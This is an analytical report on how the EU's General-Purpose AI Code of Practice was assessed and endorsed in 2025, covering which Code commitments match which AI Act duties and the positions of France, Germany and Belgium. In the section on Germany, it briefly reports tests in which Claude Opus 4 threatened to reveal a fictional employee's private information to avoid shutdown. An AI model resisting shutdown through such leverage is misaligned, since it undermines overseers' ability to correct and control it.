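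Board members voted on Thursday 31 July, and the Commission announced the result on Friday. MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) reported the announcement at 10:34 GMT, shortly after midday in Brussels and less than twelve hours before the duties began to apply.

### Why the wording was fixed by 10 July

Article 56(6) gives the assessors no power to amend a code, so they could only accept the chairs' text or find it inadequate. A government that disliked one measure could at best hope for a promise about the next version.

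Companies were also signing the Code while the assessors were considering it. Peukert notes that the signature form committed signatories to the text published on 10 July, so any change would have meant going back to each of them.

By the day of the endorsement, 26 companies had already signed the code, although Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had described endorsement as the next step, with signature to follow. The European Commission's list of 4 August names them all, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and lesser-known firms such as Lawise and Open Hippo, and lists xAI separately because it signed only one chapter. Eight of the 26 no longer appear on the list and three other companies have joined it, bringing the total to 21. The Commission gives no reasons for the departures.

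The European Commission explains that companies sign the later code on labelling AI-generated content before the assessment, on condition that the result is positive. The safeguard in the 2025 form was looser, allowing signatories to opt out within a certain period.

The early signatures made the Code more awkward to reject. The Commission had spent months trying to persuade the leading developers to sign, and by 1 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had done so. A negative assessment would have left them committed to a text with no official value.

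### The complaint about late removals

On 9 July, the day before publication, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) challenged the final text in written questions to the Commission. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they objected to the "last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. Andrews names Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak as members of the group. The MEPs also complained that nobody had consulted the Parliament on these changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

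According to the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice*, a Commission presentation on the revised text alarmed writers' and civil rights organisations, which urged Virkkunen to restore public transparency.

The MEPs were partly right about the text. The third draft had a separate commitment on public transparency, but in the published Code this is one measure within the last commitment of the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. That condition gives a provider plenty of room to conclude that it needn't publish anything. On risk assessment, Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, another law firm's summary, also describes the detail on risk frameworks as stripped back.

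The MEPs' procedural complaint was politically awkward for the Commission but legally weak, because Article 56 gives providers, but not the Parliament, a role in the drafting. Peukert's statement that the Parliament had a chance to comment on every draft doesn't contradict the complaint, which was about changes made after the third draft.

The Commission is not known to have replied publicly before the endorsement. In the press release of 10 July, Virkkunen described the Code as co-designed by AI stakeholders and aligned with their needs, which is unlikely to have reassured the group. But its members did not campaign for the Code to be rejected. Benifei told Andrews that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had obtained enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code". Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported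 that Benifei and McNamara then jointly welcomed the text as a compromise and a first level of protection, but worried about how the Commission would implement it.

Only part of the complaint was relevant to the Code's adequacy. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires providers to publish their risk reports, so a code could cover the obligations without any public transparency on systemic risk. Article 55 does require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the late changes had weakened the Code's measures on assessment and mitigation badly enough, it should have been judged inadequate. But the assessors had to compare the final text with the Act, and a measure weaker than it was in March could still be enough.

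The industry's main complaint was even less relevant to the test. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a trade group, called the final version overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. An assessor could have agreed with him and approved the Code, because a code that demands too much still covers the obligations.

### The Commission's Opinion C(2025) 5361

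Under the original Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board "shall publish their assessment", in the singular (European Union, 2024). The Commission issued an Opinion, C(2025) 5361, and the Board issued its own adequacy assessment, so they did not have to agree on a common set of reasons.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission noted in the Opinion that the Board would issue a separate assessment, so the Commission seems to have drafted its reasons without waiting for the Board's. The two bodies also issued separate assessments of the code on labelling. Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, dates the Commission's Opinion on that code to 8 July 2026 and the Board's assessment to the following day.

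CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the Commission concluded the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Article 56(6) has only the verb "cover". The Commission's addition of "adequately" suggests that it read the test as one of quality as well as completeness, which is the better reading of Article 56(6).

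The Commission's findings on the Transparency chapter concern Annex XI of the Act, which lists what a model's technical documentation must contain. Section 1 applies to every provider, and Section 2 adds items for models with systemic risk, such as evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing. The Commission found that the Code addresses both sections, and it counted the Model Documentation Form among the Code's practical tools.

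The Commission was more guarded on copyright. It emphasised that taking part in the Code does not replace a provider's wider obligations under EU law, particularly copyright law. The Copyright chapter has a similar disclaimer. The Commission could therefore find that the chapter covers the duty to have a copyright *policy* without deciding whether training on protected works is lawful in a given case. This is a large omission for rightsholders, but it is consistent with Article 53, which requires providers to have a policy.

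For the Safety and Security chapter, the Commission pointed to the methods signatories must use to evaluate models, including adversarial testing, red-teaming (staged attacks by a team that looks for weaknesses) and simulations. Digital Policy Alert reports that the evaluations must be reproducible and inform the decision on whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission also credited the chapter for its appendices on types of risk and how to mitigate them.

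The main reservation was that the Code lacked performance indicators. The second draft had included them, but the chairs later removed them. The Commission accepted their absence partly because it considered the Code's reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for the time being.

The Commission had been stricter six months earlier with a code on disinformation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators under that law found that the disinformation code met the legal conditions. But they also called on its signatories to implement "structural indicators" for measuring the code's effect and to develop their system for responding quickly during elections and crises, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of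 Practice*. CADE mentions no such requests to the signatories of the AI Code. The comparison is a little unfair, because platforms had been working with the disinformation code for years and there was something to measure. Still, the earlier case shows that an assessor can approve a code and make requests of its signatories at the same time.

### Monitoring and the promise of revision

According to CADE's summary, the AI Office is to monitor how signatories implement the Code and coordinate updates at least every two years. New technology, newly recognised risks or experience with enforcement could each prompt a revision. The Opinion also does not rule out a new assessment of the Code's adequacy. Article 56 does not set a two-year interval, so that timetable comes from the Code rather than the Act.

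Some governments wanted an earlier review. Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns* quotes Vanessa Matz, Belgium's minister for digitalisation, as saying that Belgium "and other European countries" had stressed that the endorsement was not the end of the process. According to Matz, the Commission acknowledged that the Code "may need to be" evaluated and amended "sooner than legally required". This is the only concession a government is known to have obtained during the assessment. Matz had just lost the vote and had reason to show that Belgium had gained something, and the acknowledgement committed the Commission to very little because it set no date.

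The Board's assessment is much less well known than the Opinion. On its page about the Board, the European Commission gives the conclusion in one sentence and then refers readers to the Opinion. CADE and Digital Policy Alert also take their accounts of the reasoning from the Opinion. Public discussion has therefore treated the Commission's reasons as those of both bodies, although a government could have voted for the Code without sharing them, perhaps because it preferred a flawed code to none.

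### Which commitment covers which duty

The European Commission assigns the Transparency and Copyright chapters to Article 53 and the Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Opinion contains more specific matches for documentation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The other matches in the table follow from the wording of the commitments.

| Duty in the Act | Commitment in the Code | What a signatory does |
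|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a): technical documentation for the authorities | Transparency, Commitment 1 | Documents the model, keeps the record current and supplies it on request |
| Article 53(1)(b): information for firms that build on the model | Transparency, Commitment 1 | Gives those firms the parts of the documentation they need |
| Article 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Copyright, Commitment 1 | Adopts a policy and carries out five measures, including respect for opt-outs |
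| Article 53(1)(d): public summary of training content | None | Fills in the AI Office's mandatory template, as non-signatories also must |
| Article 55(1)(a): model evaluation | Safety and Security, mainly Commitment 3 | Evaluates the model as part of analysing its risks |
| Article 55(1)(b): assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Safety and Security, mainly Commitments 1 to 5 and 8 | Adopts a Framework, identifies, analyses and mitigates risks, and assigns responsibility for them |
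| Article 55(1)(c): serious incidents | Safety and Security, Commitment 9 | Tracks, documents and reports incidents by fixed deadlines |
| Article 55(1)(d): cybersecurity | Safety and Security, Commitment 6 | Protects the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack |

Commitments 7 and 10 in the Safety and Security chapter, which don't belong to any single duty, require signatories to report on each model to the AI Office and to keep records. This lets the AI Office check whether signatories are meeting the other commitments.

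Seven of the eight duties have a commitment, but the matches differ a lot in quality, as two of them illustrate.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but the Act sets no specific deadline for general-purpose models. It also defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, the finished products, rather than the models inside them.

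Commitment 9 deals with both problems. A signatory must report if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. The deadline for the first report runs from the moment it becomes aware of the model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
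- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days afterward.

The Code covers this obligation under any interpretation. A regulator can check whether a signatory met the deadlines, and it would be difficult to argue that a signatory that met them had delayed unduly. The assessors also had a benchmark, because the deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days match those in Article 73 of the Act for similar incidents with high-risk systems. The five-day deadline is for cybersecurity breaches, which are not a separate category in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The industry could plausibly say that the Code goes further than the law on this point, but the coverage test gave the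 assessors no reason to object.

The Code has no commitment on the training summary required by Article 53(1)(d), although Article 56(2) lists the summary's level of detail among the issues a code should cover. Article 53(1)(d) also requires providers to follow a template from the AI Office, so the Act left the level of detail to both the code and the template. The AI Office resolved this overlap by writing the template in-house. Peukert reports that the Office presented its preliminary ideas to the participants in the Code process once and let them comment in writing.

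If "cover the obligations" means that a code must address every duty in the two articles, this Code did not meet the requirement. The Commission's positive assessment makes sense only if a code may omit a duty that another instrument handles. That reading is reasonable, because any commitment in the Code on the omitted duty would have had to repeat or contradict the template, and neither would have helped a provider. The Commission also published the template eight days before the endorsement, so nothing was missing by 1 August.

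This choice meant that the Board had no role in assessing how much detail providers must disclose about their training data, because Article 56(6) applies to codes and not to templates. That question was one of those that mattered most to governments with strong creative industries. However, the template binds every provider, including Meta, whereas a commitment in the Code would have bound only signatories.

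### How the Board voted

The Commission lists no Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October 2025, yet according to Belga, Belgium voted against the Code on 31 July because it found its copyright protection too weak. The simplest explanation is that the Board decided in writing, as its rules allow. Neither the Commission nor Belga describes the procedure, and the Board could also have held an online meeting that is not on the list.

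If the vote was in writing, the AI Office would have had to send out the papers by about 24 July, two weeks after the Code came out, because the rules require at least five working days for replies. National officials would have had at most three weeks with the final text, at the start of the summer holidays, and perhaps only one week with the proposed assessment.

Because silence counts as agreement, the proposal would have failed only if at least 14 of the 27 members had actively withheld their support.

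The vote tally does not appear to be public. Since the assessment was positive and needed a simple majority, between 14 and 26 states must have supported it or been counted as supporting it. Belgium is the only state known to have voted against. Even a published total, such as 25 to 2, would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 25 had replied.

The Board had more time to discuss the labelling code than the General-Purpose AI Code. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that members reviewed the final version of the labelling code at their meeting in June 2026, four weeks before the Board's assessment. In 2025, the last listed meeting was ten days before the General-Purpose AI Code was published, so any discussion of the published text must have happened outside the listed meetings.

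Peukert writes that "no formal voting took place", which seems to contradict the Belgian report, but the remark is about the whole process of drafting, signing and approving the Code and is part of an argument about who was accountable for it. Participants in the working groups never voted on the drafts, and Peukert may not have counted a written procedure in which silence means consent as a formal vote. If Peukert meant that the Board took no vote, Matz is the better source, as a Belgian minister describing the Belgian government's own decision.

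### Whether the assessors rubber-stamped the Code

In Peukert's view, the Commission and the Board "rubber-stamped" a text that already respected every key actor's red lines.

This argument is convincing in the Commission's case. The AI Office had organised the drafting, worked with the chairs throughout and given them legal advice. If it had thought that the text failed to cover Article 55, it would have raised the problem long before 10 July. Its staff already knew the Code and did not need three weeks to study it. A quick approval is not necessarily careless if the real examination came earlier. But the AI Office was judging a text that it had helped to shape, and finding the Code inadequate would have meant criticising its own work.

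The claim about red lines needs a qualification for the member states, because Belgium voted against the Code and was evidently not satisfied with it. Peukert's argument can support the narrower claim that the Code satisfied enough governments, since Belgium could not block it alone. The speed of the Board's approval does not prove that the other governments were content. The duties were due to apply on 2 August and no substitute was ready, so a government with serious doubts had good reason to let the Code through and press for an early revision. Matz's account suggests that Belgium was not the only one pressing for an early revision.

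Peukert also regards the two positive assessments as the strongest sources of the Code's "input legitimacy", the legitimacy a rule gains from who took part in making it. This view is hard to reconcile with the charge of rubber-stamping. The Board's approval has some democratic value, since its members answer to elected governments and at least one of them used the vote to object publicly. But the members could not amend the text, had little time to study it and would have left companies without guidance if they had refused it. Their approval is better evidence that most governments were willing to accept the Code than that they had independently checked it against Articles 53 and 55.

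## France and Germany, from the 2023 proposal for codes to the 2025 endorsement

In November 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for "foundation models", the usual name at the time for large general-purpose models. They made the proposal in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is an informal document that governments circulate to influence a negotiation.

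France, Germany and Italy proposed codes in a non-paper late in the negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission's original 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose AI models. After the release of ChatGPT, the member states in the Council agreed that the Commission should be able to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems, and the European Parliament wanted specific duties for foundation models. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, the negotiators had already settled on a tiered approach, with stricter controls for the most powerful models. Agence Europe described the non-paper as a U-turn by the three governments and a compromise based on tiers as now less likely.

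### What the three governments proposed in 2023

The three governments argued mainly that the Act should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology. The same model can draft a birthday card or screen job applicants, and on this view the law should regulate the screening, where the risk arises. They therefore accepted rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, the finished products, but opposed "un-tested norms" for the models inside them. For models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles that the G7 countries were developing in their Hiroshima process.

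Under the governments' proposal for "mandatory self-regulation", every developer would have to publish a model card for each foundation model, explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments listed the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security as examples of what a card could contain. The self-regulatory element was that developers' own "best practices within the developers community" would guide the details.

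An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer's breaches to the body, and it would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could set up a system of sanctions if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the problem. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact.

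One reason the governments gave was that European companies needed room to emerge amid global competition. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to play in the "top AI league worldwide", according to DailyAI.

They also had a commercial reason for opposing two tiers. According to The Decoder, under an earlier idea a code of conduct would have bound only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments worried that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. An exemption would have spared these providers some paperwork, but it could also have given the impression that nobody had checked their models.

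The argument about uses is reasonable for many risks, but it has a serious weakness. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model, and the same flaw may appear in hundreds of other products. Some risks, such as the theft of a model's weights, don't depend on any particular use. The three governments seem to have partly accepted this, since they wanted codes to ensure that information reached firms further down the supply chain and to protect the models against abuse.

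Critics objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises, and on 28 November a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern. The criticism was a little unfair, because the proposal included a body that could check the model cards, although at first it could act against violations only by publicising them.

### How much of the proposal survived

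The legislators adopted the idea of codes but attached them to binding duties.

| Issue | Proposal of November 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Role of codes | Take the place of legal duties for the time being | Help providers show that they meet the legal duties in Articles 53 and 55 |
| Information about models | A mandatory model card | Mandatory documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model |
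| Different tiers of models | None | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Supervision | A governance body may check model cards | The Commission supervises providers and can demand information |
| Sanctions | None at first, and later only if breaches persist | Fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Standards | A possible addition | Harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity once they exist |

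The three governments opposed binding rules for models and a second tier, the two points they cared about most, and lost on both. They did better on the method, since a provider can still choose how to comply. The year without fines also slightly resembles the observation period they proposed, although it ended on a fixed date regardless of whether any provider had broken the rules.

Neither the Council's nor the Parliament's earlier position included codes of practice for model providers, so the non-paper is the most likely source of the idea. However, the final negotiations were private, and there is no public account of who put codes into the text.

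The 2025 process went beyond what the three governments had suggested in two ways. The experts who wrote the Code did not need the companies' agreement on each measure, whereas the 2023 proposal referred to best practices within the developer community. Article 56 also gave each government a vote in the Board on whether the Code was adequate. In 2023 they had not asked for a role in judging a code and had left the checking to a European body.

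### What France wanted from the Code

After the Act became law, France sent the Commission a paper calling for the Code to be completed. In the paper, which MLex quotes, France also asked for guidelines on the Act's definitions and on how the Act fits with existing laws for particular sectors.

This can be reconciled with the 2023 position. France had not wanted binding duties for models, but the duties were coming anyway, and without a code companies would have had to guess what those duties meant. In 2023 the three governments had already described legal certainty and predictability as "of utmost importance". Still, a government can want a code finished without liking what is in it, so the paper is weak evidence of what France thought of particular measures.

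Clara Chappaz, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, gave a fuller account of the government's general approach on 18 March 2025, a week after the chairs published the third draft and six days before the Board discussed it. She told the foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly that the rules must not hold back innovation in practice, and promised that France would apply the Act in a balanced way that favoured innovation. According to the transcript, the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), she also said that France had always argued for regulating AI through its uses and that the Act does this. She was right about most of the Act, but Articles 53 and 55 apply to models regardless of their use, an approach France had opposed.

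Chappaz worked under the economy ministry. On copyright, the most specific French claims about the Code came from the culture ministry, then under Rachida Dati. On 4 August 2025, three days after the endorsement, Dati responded to a joint declaration by European and international rightsholders. In the French Ministry of Culture's *Regulation on artificial intelligence* (2025), an English version of the statement, the ministry claimed to have ensured that the Code "fully incorporates French positions on copyright". It mentioned two points:

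- the Code's provisions do not replace copyright law or excuse anyone from complying with it;
- the Code prohibits any training on pirate sites.

The disclaimer helps rightsholders because it makes it harder for a company to cite its signature as a defence in a copyright case. But it was a small concession, since a voluntary code could not have overridden EU copyright law even if the chairs had left the disclaimer out.

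The measure on pirate sites has more substance, although the ministry described it too broadly. According to King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, the Code expects signatories' web crawlers to exclude websites known for hosting pirated content. The measure applies only to crawling, so a company can still end up with pirated books in a dataset it obtains from somebody else.

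"Fully" is the hardest word to defend, because in the same statement Dati maintained that any use of a protected work, including in AI, requires authorisation and payment. The Code relies on opt-outs, so a rightsholder who does not opt out receives neither a request for permission nor a fee. The ministry may have meant only that the Code included what France had asked the chairs for, in which case France had asked for much less than its culture minister believed the law required.

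It is also unclear how France obtained the two points. The French Ministry of Culture used the words "nous avons obtenu" ("we obtained"), which suggests a negotiation, but did not describe one. Rightsholders and other governments may have pressed for the same things. Dati was answering unhappy rightsholders and had good reason to present the result as a French success.

### Differences within France

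The digital and culture ministers differed in emphasis but did not publicly disagree about the Code. Chappaz too told the committee that authors create works, not data. She expected the Commission's template for summaries of training content to help authors exercise their rights, and she cited the agreement between the news agency Agence France-Presse and Mistral AI as a sign that the two sides could work together. Dati described authorisation and fair pay as requirements. The two ministers launched a consultation between the cultural sector and AI developers, which was meant, according to Dati's statement, to produce an agreed model of payment. Its conclusions were due in November 2025, several months too late to affect the Code.

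The sharper disagreement was between the French government and the Senate. On 14 May 2025, the Senate's European affairs committee adopted a formal opinion, *Avis politique relatif au code de bonnes pratiques en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2025), on the third draft. The senators regretted the draft's lack of ambition and urged the Commission not to endorse any code that fell short of the Act. They accused AI providers of using their signatures as blackmail.

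The senators also thought it too weak for the draft to require only "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model memorises protected works. They rejected robots.txt as the way to express an opt-out because it only signals a refusal and can't stop anyone from collecting the content. They preferred TDMRep, a protocol designed for reserving rights against text and data mining.

The senators were just as unhappy with the planned template, which would have let providers list only 10% of the websites they had used for each type of data. They wanted providers to list every web address and the date of collection, and argued that trade secrecy protects a company's algorithms but not its data.

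The final Code kept robots.txt, so Dati's claim that it fully incorporated "French positions" would have been wrong if those positions had included the Senate's. But the Senate does not speak for the government or for France's representative on the Board.

### France on the timing of the Act

In the paper where it asked for the Code, France also called for a "legislative pause" during the Commission's current term. It wanted the Commission to stop proposing new laws for a while, not to postpone the AI Act. During the pause, the Commission would concentrate on tools to help companies follow existing laws, which included finishing the Code.

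Industry groups wanted to postpone the Act itself. King & Spalding reported that the Commission refused to "stop the clock" in July 2025. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule.

CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reported that by November 2025 the French government supported postponing the Act's high-risk rules by a year. The pause would not have suspended the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which had already been in force for three months, so wanting more time for hospitals and manufacturers did not necessarily mean that France was dissatisfied with the Code. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* that France also wanted deeper reforms to the Act, and sought to handle the postponement separately to leave time for them.

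### France in the Board

France's vote on 31 July 2025 is not public. The European Commission (2025) came closest to describing France's role in a letter of 18 August to Jean-François Rapin, the chair of the Senate committee. It assured Rapin that France, like all member states, had been closely involved in drawing up the Code, including through the Board's group on general-purpose models, and had been able to give its views when member states assessed the Code's adequacy.

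The Commission described the opportunities every state had to comment on the Code, but this could not have told Rapin what his own government had said. The Board's minutes name a government only at its request, so what the French government told the Board, if anything, remains unknown. The Commission added that it had passed the Senate's opinion to the experts writing the Code before they finished it.

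Dati's satisfaction with the Code makes a French vote in favour plausible, but it came from one ministry after the result was known and concerned only copyright. It does not establish how France voted or what the French government thought of the Safety and Security chapter.

### Germany before and after May 2025

The German view of the Code's content is harder to establish than the French one. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, and Wissing represented Germany in the negotiations on the Act. Their government's best-documented position is in the non-paper, which concerned whether the EU should have binding rules for models at all. The first draft of the Code appeared a year later, so the non-paper does not show what the German government thought of the Code's measures on evaluations or incident reports.

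A new German government took office in May 2025. On 21 July, ten days before the Board's vote, its new Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation sent answers to 30 questions from the AfD, an opposition party, about AI systems that act autonomously. The AfD's members of parliament were worried by tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal private information about a fictional employee to avoid being shut down. The Bundestag published the government's reply as *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Aufsicht* (2025).

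The ministry explained that the AI Act already regulates general-purpose models, that the AI Office supervises them directly, and that Germany planned no national rules for models. It described the EU rules as comprehensive. Less than two years earlier, a German government had opposed binding rules for these models, and its successor now cited the EU rules as a reason not to legislate nationally. This need not mean that the government had come to favour binding rules. Any government has to work with existing law, and referring to the EU rules was a convenient way to answer 30 questions from the opposition.

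The Code came up when the AfD asked whether independent ethics commissions would analyse the risks of new models before they were authorised. The ministry replied that general-purpose models do not need authorisation, but that providers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk. It added that the Code provides for external evaluations of those models. The government thus cited the Code as a safeguard before the Board had assessed it. The AfD had not asked whether the government thought the measure was good enough, and the government did not say.

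In the same reply, the ministry said that Germany was actively contributing to the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI. It made no similar statement about the Code, but little can be inferred from this, because the ministry mentioned the guidelines in answer to a question about how to distinguish prohibited from high-risk systems.

Germany's new government was already calling for a one-year pause in the high-risk rules when France joined it in November 2025. CADE links the debate to a summit in Berlin where leaders described simpler rules as essential for competitiveness. Both countries' requests concerned the high-risk rules, not the duties that the Code covers.

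Germany's vote on the Code is not public either, and neither its wish for a delay nor its reply to the AfD is good evidence of how it voted. A government that found the Act burdensome might have voted for the Code because the Code made the burden more predictable, or against it because it agreed with the companies that found the Code too demanding. Even if France and Germany had both joined Belgium in voting against the Code, the other 24 states could have approved it.

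### Whether Mistral and Aleph Alpha shaped these positions

Critics blamed the 2023 non-paper on pressure from Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which were developing foundation models in France and Germany. In March 2025, Arnaud Le Gall, an opposition member of the National Assembly, repeated the accusation to Chappaz. He said the EU had used innovation as a pretext to weaken its requirements in 2023 and 2024, partly because of pressure from the American technology giants and partly to meet requests from Mistral.

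Chappaz neither confirmed nor denied that Mistral had made such requests, and she may simply have preferred not to discuss them. She defended the company's partnership with Microsoft, arguing that French developers need large distributors to reach customers, and repeated that France had always wanted to regulate uses. Earlier in the hearing she had described Mistral as one of France's champions. The French National Assembly transcript therefore shows that the government openly wanted Mistral to succeed, but Le Gall offered no evidence of a particular request or of its effect on French policy.

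The non-paper gives the accusation some support. Italy, France and Germany wrote that they wanted European players to emerge, and their proposal would have spared those players binding duties and early fines. A government is also likely to hear the concern that customers might lose trust in smaller European providers from the providers themselves. But a government can notice that it has a promising AI company without being lobbied, and the large American developers would have benefited from lighter rules too. It is fair to conclude that the governments had the interests of their own AI companies in mind, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the companies changed their governments' position or only encouraged one that already existed.

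There is even less evidence for 2025. Both companies signed the Code, but so did Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and signing shows only that a company was willing to accept the final text. No public evidence connects Aleph Alpha with a German position on the Code.

France's culture ministry publicly took a position that would have been expensive for Mistral, because a developer that had to get permission and pay for every protected work in its training data would face much higher costs than one that only had to respect opt-outs. Mistral may still have influenced the economy ministry, but it clearly did not determine everything the French government said about AI and copyright.

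## Belgium's vote against the Code and the positions of other states

Belgium's reported objections to the Code were all about copyright. According to Belga News Agency, the Belgian government thought the text had improved since the original version but still gave authors too few guarantees. It saw the Code as a source of protection in addition to the AI Act, and thought stronger commitments in it would protect authors better.

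During the discussions, Belgium asked for a simpler opt-out for rightsholders, fair compensation, and a ban on crawling websites that distribute illegal content, including non-commercial ones. The final copyright chapter partly meets the requests on opt-outs and illegal sites but does not address compensation.

### The request for a simpler opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights. Dutch copyright scholar Hugenholtz reports in *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht* (2026) that courts in Hamburg and Munich have accepted that AI companies can rely on this exception. The opt-out is therefore the main control that European authors have over AI training.

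Robots.txt is a poor tool for many rightsholders because website operators control the file. A musician can't edit the robots.txt of a streaming platform, and a photographer can't edit the one on a newspaper's site that printed the picture. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, reported that rightsholders wanted the second draft to recognise more methods, such as opt-outs in a website's terms of use and standards like C2PA and ISCC, which attach information to a file or identify it by its content. Some also wanted the AI Office to keep a list of accepted methods.

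According to COMMUNIA, the chair responsible for copyright insisted throughout the drafting that only robots.txt could be a firm commitment, because it was the only international standard available. The chair offered "best efforts" for everything else. Rightsholders and COMMUNIA, who disagree about much else in copyright, both opposed this. The final version is stronger and also requires signatories to obey other machine-readable protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted. Protocols without a formal standard also count if they are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in a process that the EU facilitates.

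Under those conditions, a photographer who puts a "no AI training" tag in an image file can't rely on the Code merely because a crawler could read the tag. Somebody has to standardise the tag first, or rightsholders and AI providers have to agree on it, and providers have little reason to hurry.

The Code makes opt-outs somewhat easier to use. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how these handle opt-outs, and let rightsholders sign up for automatic updates. COMMUNIA is right that the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but it goes too far in saying that the final version dropped every commitment to public disclosure. The Code also only encourages companies that run search engines to ensure that opting out of training does not hurt a site's place in search results, so a newspaper that gets many of its readers through Google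 may be reluctant to opt out.

Overall, Belgium got an opt-out that will eventually work in more ways, but not one that is much simpler for an individual author today.

### The request on illegal sites

Under the third draft of the copyright section, which the European Commission published in March 2025, signatories had to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep their crawlers off piracy domains. The final Code requires them to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright and related rights on a commercial scale". An EU website is to link to the authorities' lists of these sites.

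Belgium objected to the commercial limit. The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property describes acts on a commercial scale as those done for direct or indirect economic advantage. Under that definition, a volunteer-run library of pirated books with no fees or advertising could fall outside the commitment. The concern was reasonable, because such a library may be more useful for training a language model than a commercial site full of pirated films.

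The need for official recognition leaves another gap. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, by the Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen, argued that court cases take so long, and pirate services are so numerous, that AI companies could essentially get hold of all books, music, films and sports broadcasts. The final version kept the recognition requirement.

The group exaggerated, because the Code does not make it lawful to copy from an unlisted pirate site. A company that does so may still be liable under copyright law. There is also a practical case for using official lists, because a crawler visits an enormous number of sites and a company can't judge the legality of each one before visiting it. As reported, the Belgian request did not propose a way for a crawler to recognise an illegal site that no authority had listed.

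The drafters could more easily have dealt with datasets that companies obtain from others. Earlier drafts required signatories to check such datasets, but the final version does not. COMMUNIA reports that the chair told the last plenary that these checks might be removed because every category of stakeholder had criticised them.

### Could the assessors have demanded compensation?

Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act does not specify what the policy should contain, so the Code's drafters had some freedom in writing it. But the policy has to follow existing law, and the text and data mining exception in the 2019 directive does not require payment. Authors who want to be paid have to opt out and then negotiate a licence, and the Code does not affect such agreements.

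Another reason Hugenholtz gives for not expecting too much from Article 53 is that a duty to have a policy is different from a duty to comply perfectly with copyright law. No company document could cover every detail of that law, which is complicated, sometimes contradictory, and varies between member states because they implement EU directives differently. Hugenholtz therefore reads the article as requiring concrete precautions that the AI Office can supervise, above all respect for opt-outs. A policy can meet that requirement without providing for payment.

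The technology associations similarly argued during the drafting that a code should clarify existing duties without adding new ones. The European Commission maintains that the Code does this.

However, the final chapter does not fully follow that principle. It requires signatories to take technical measures against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content. Hugenholtz considers this the most remarkable of the five copyright measures because it goes further than the text and data mining rules. He thinks it goes beyond EU copyright law altogether where it concerns a provider's liability for what users do, because the EU has not harmonised most rules on such liability.

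Belgium could reasonably have asked why a voluntary code could go beyond existing law on outputs but not on payment. Article 56 calls for codes to cover "at least" the duties in the Act, so the chairs were free to propose a payment measure, although most signatories would probably have refused to sign a code that included one.

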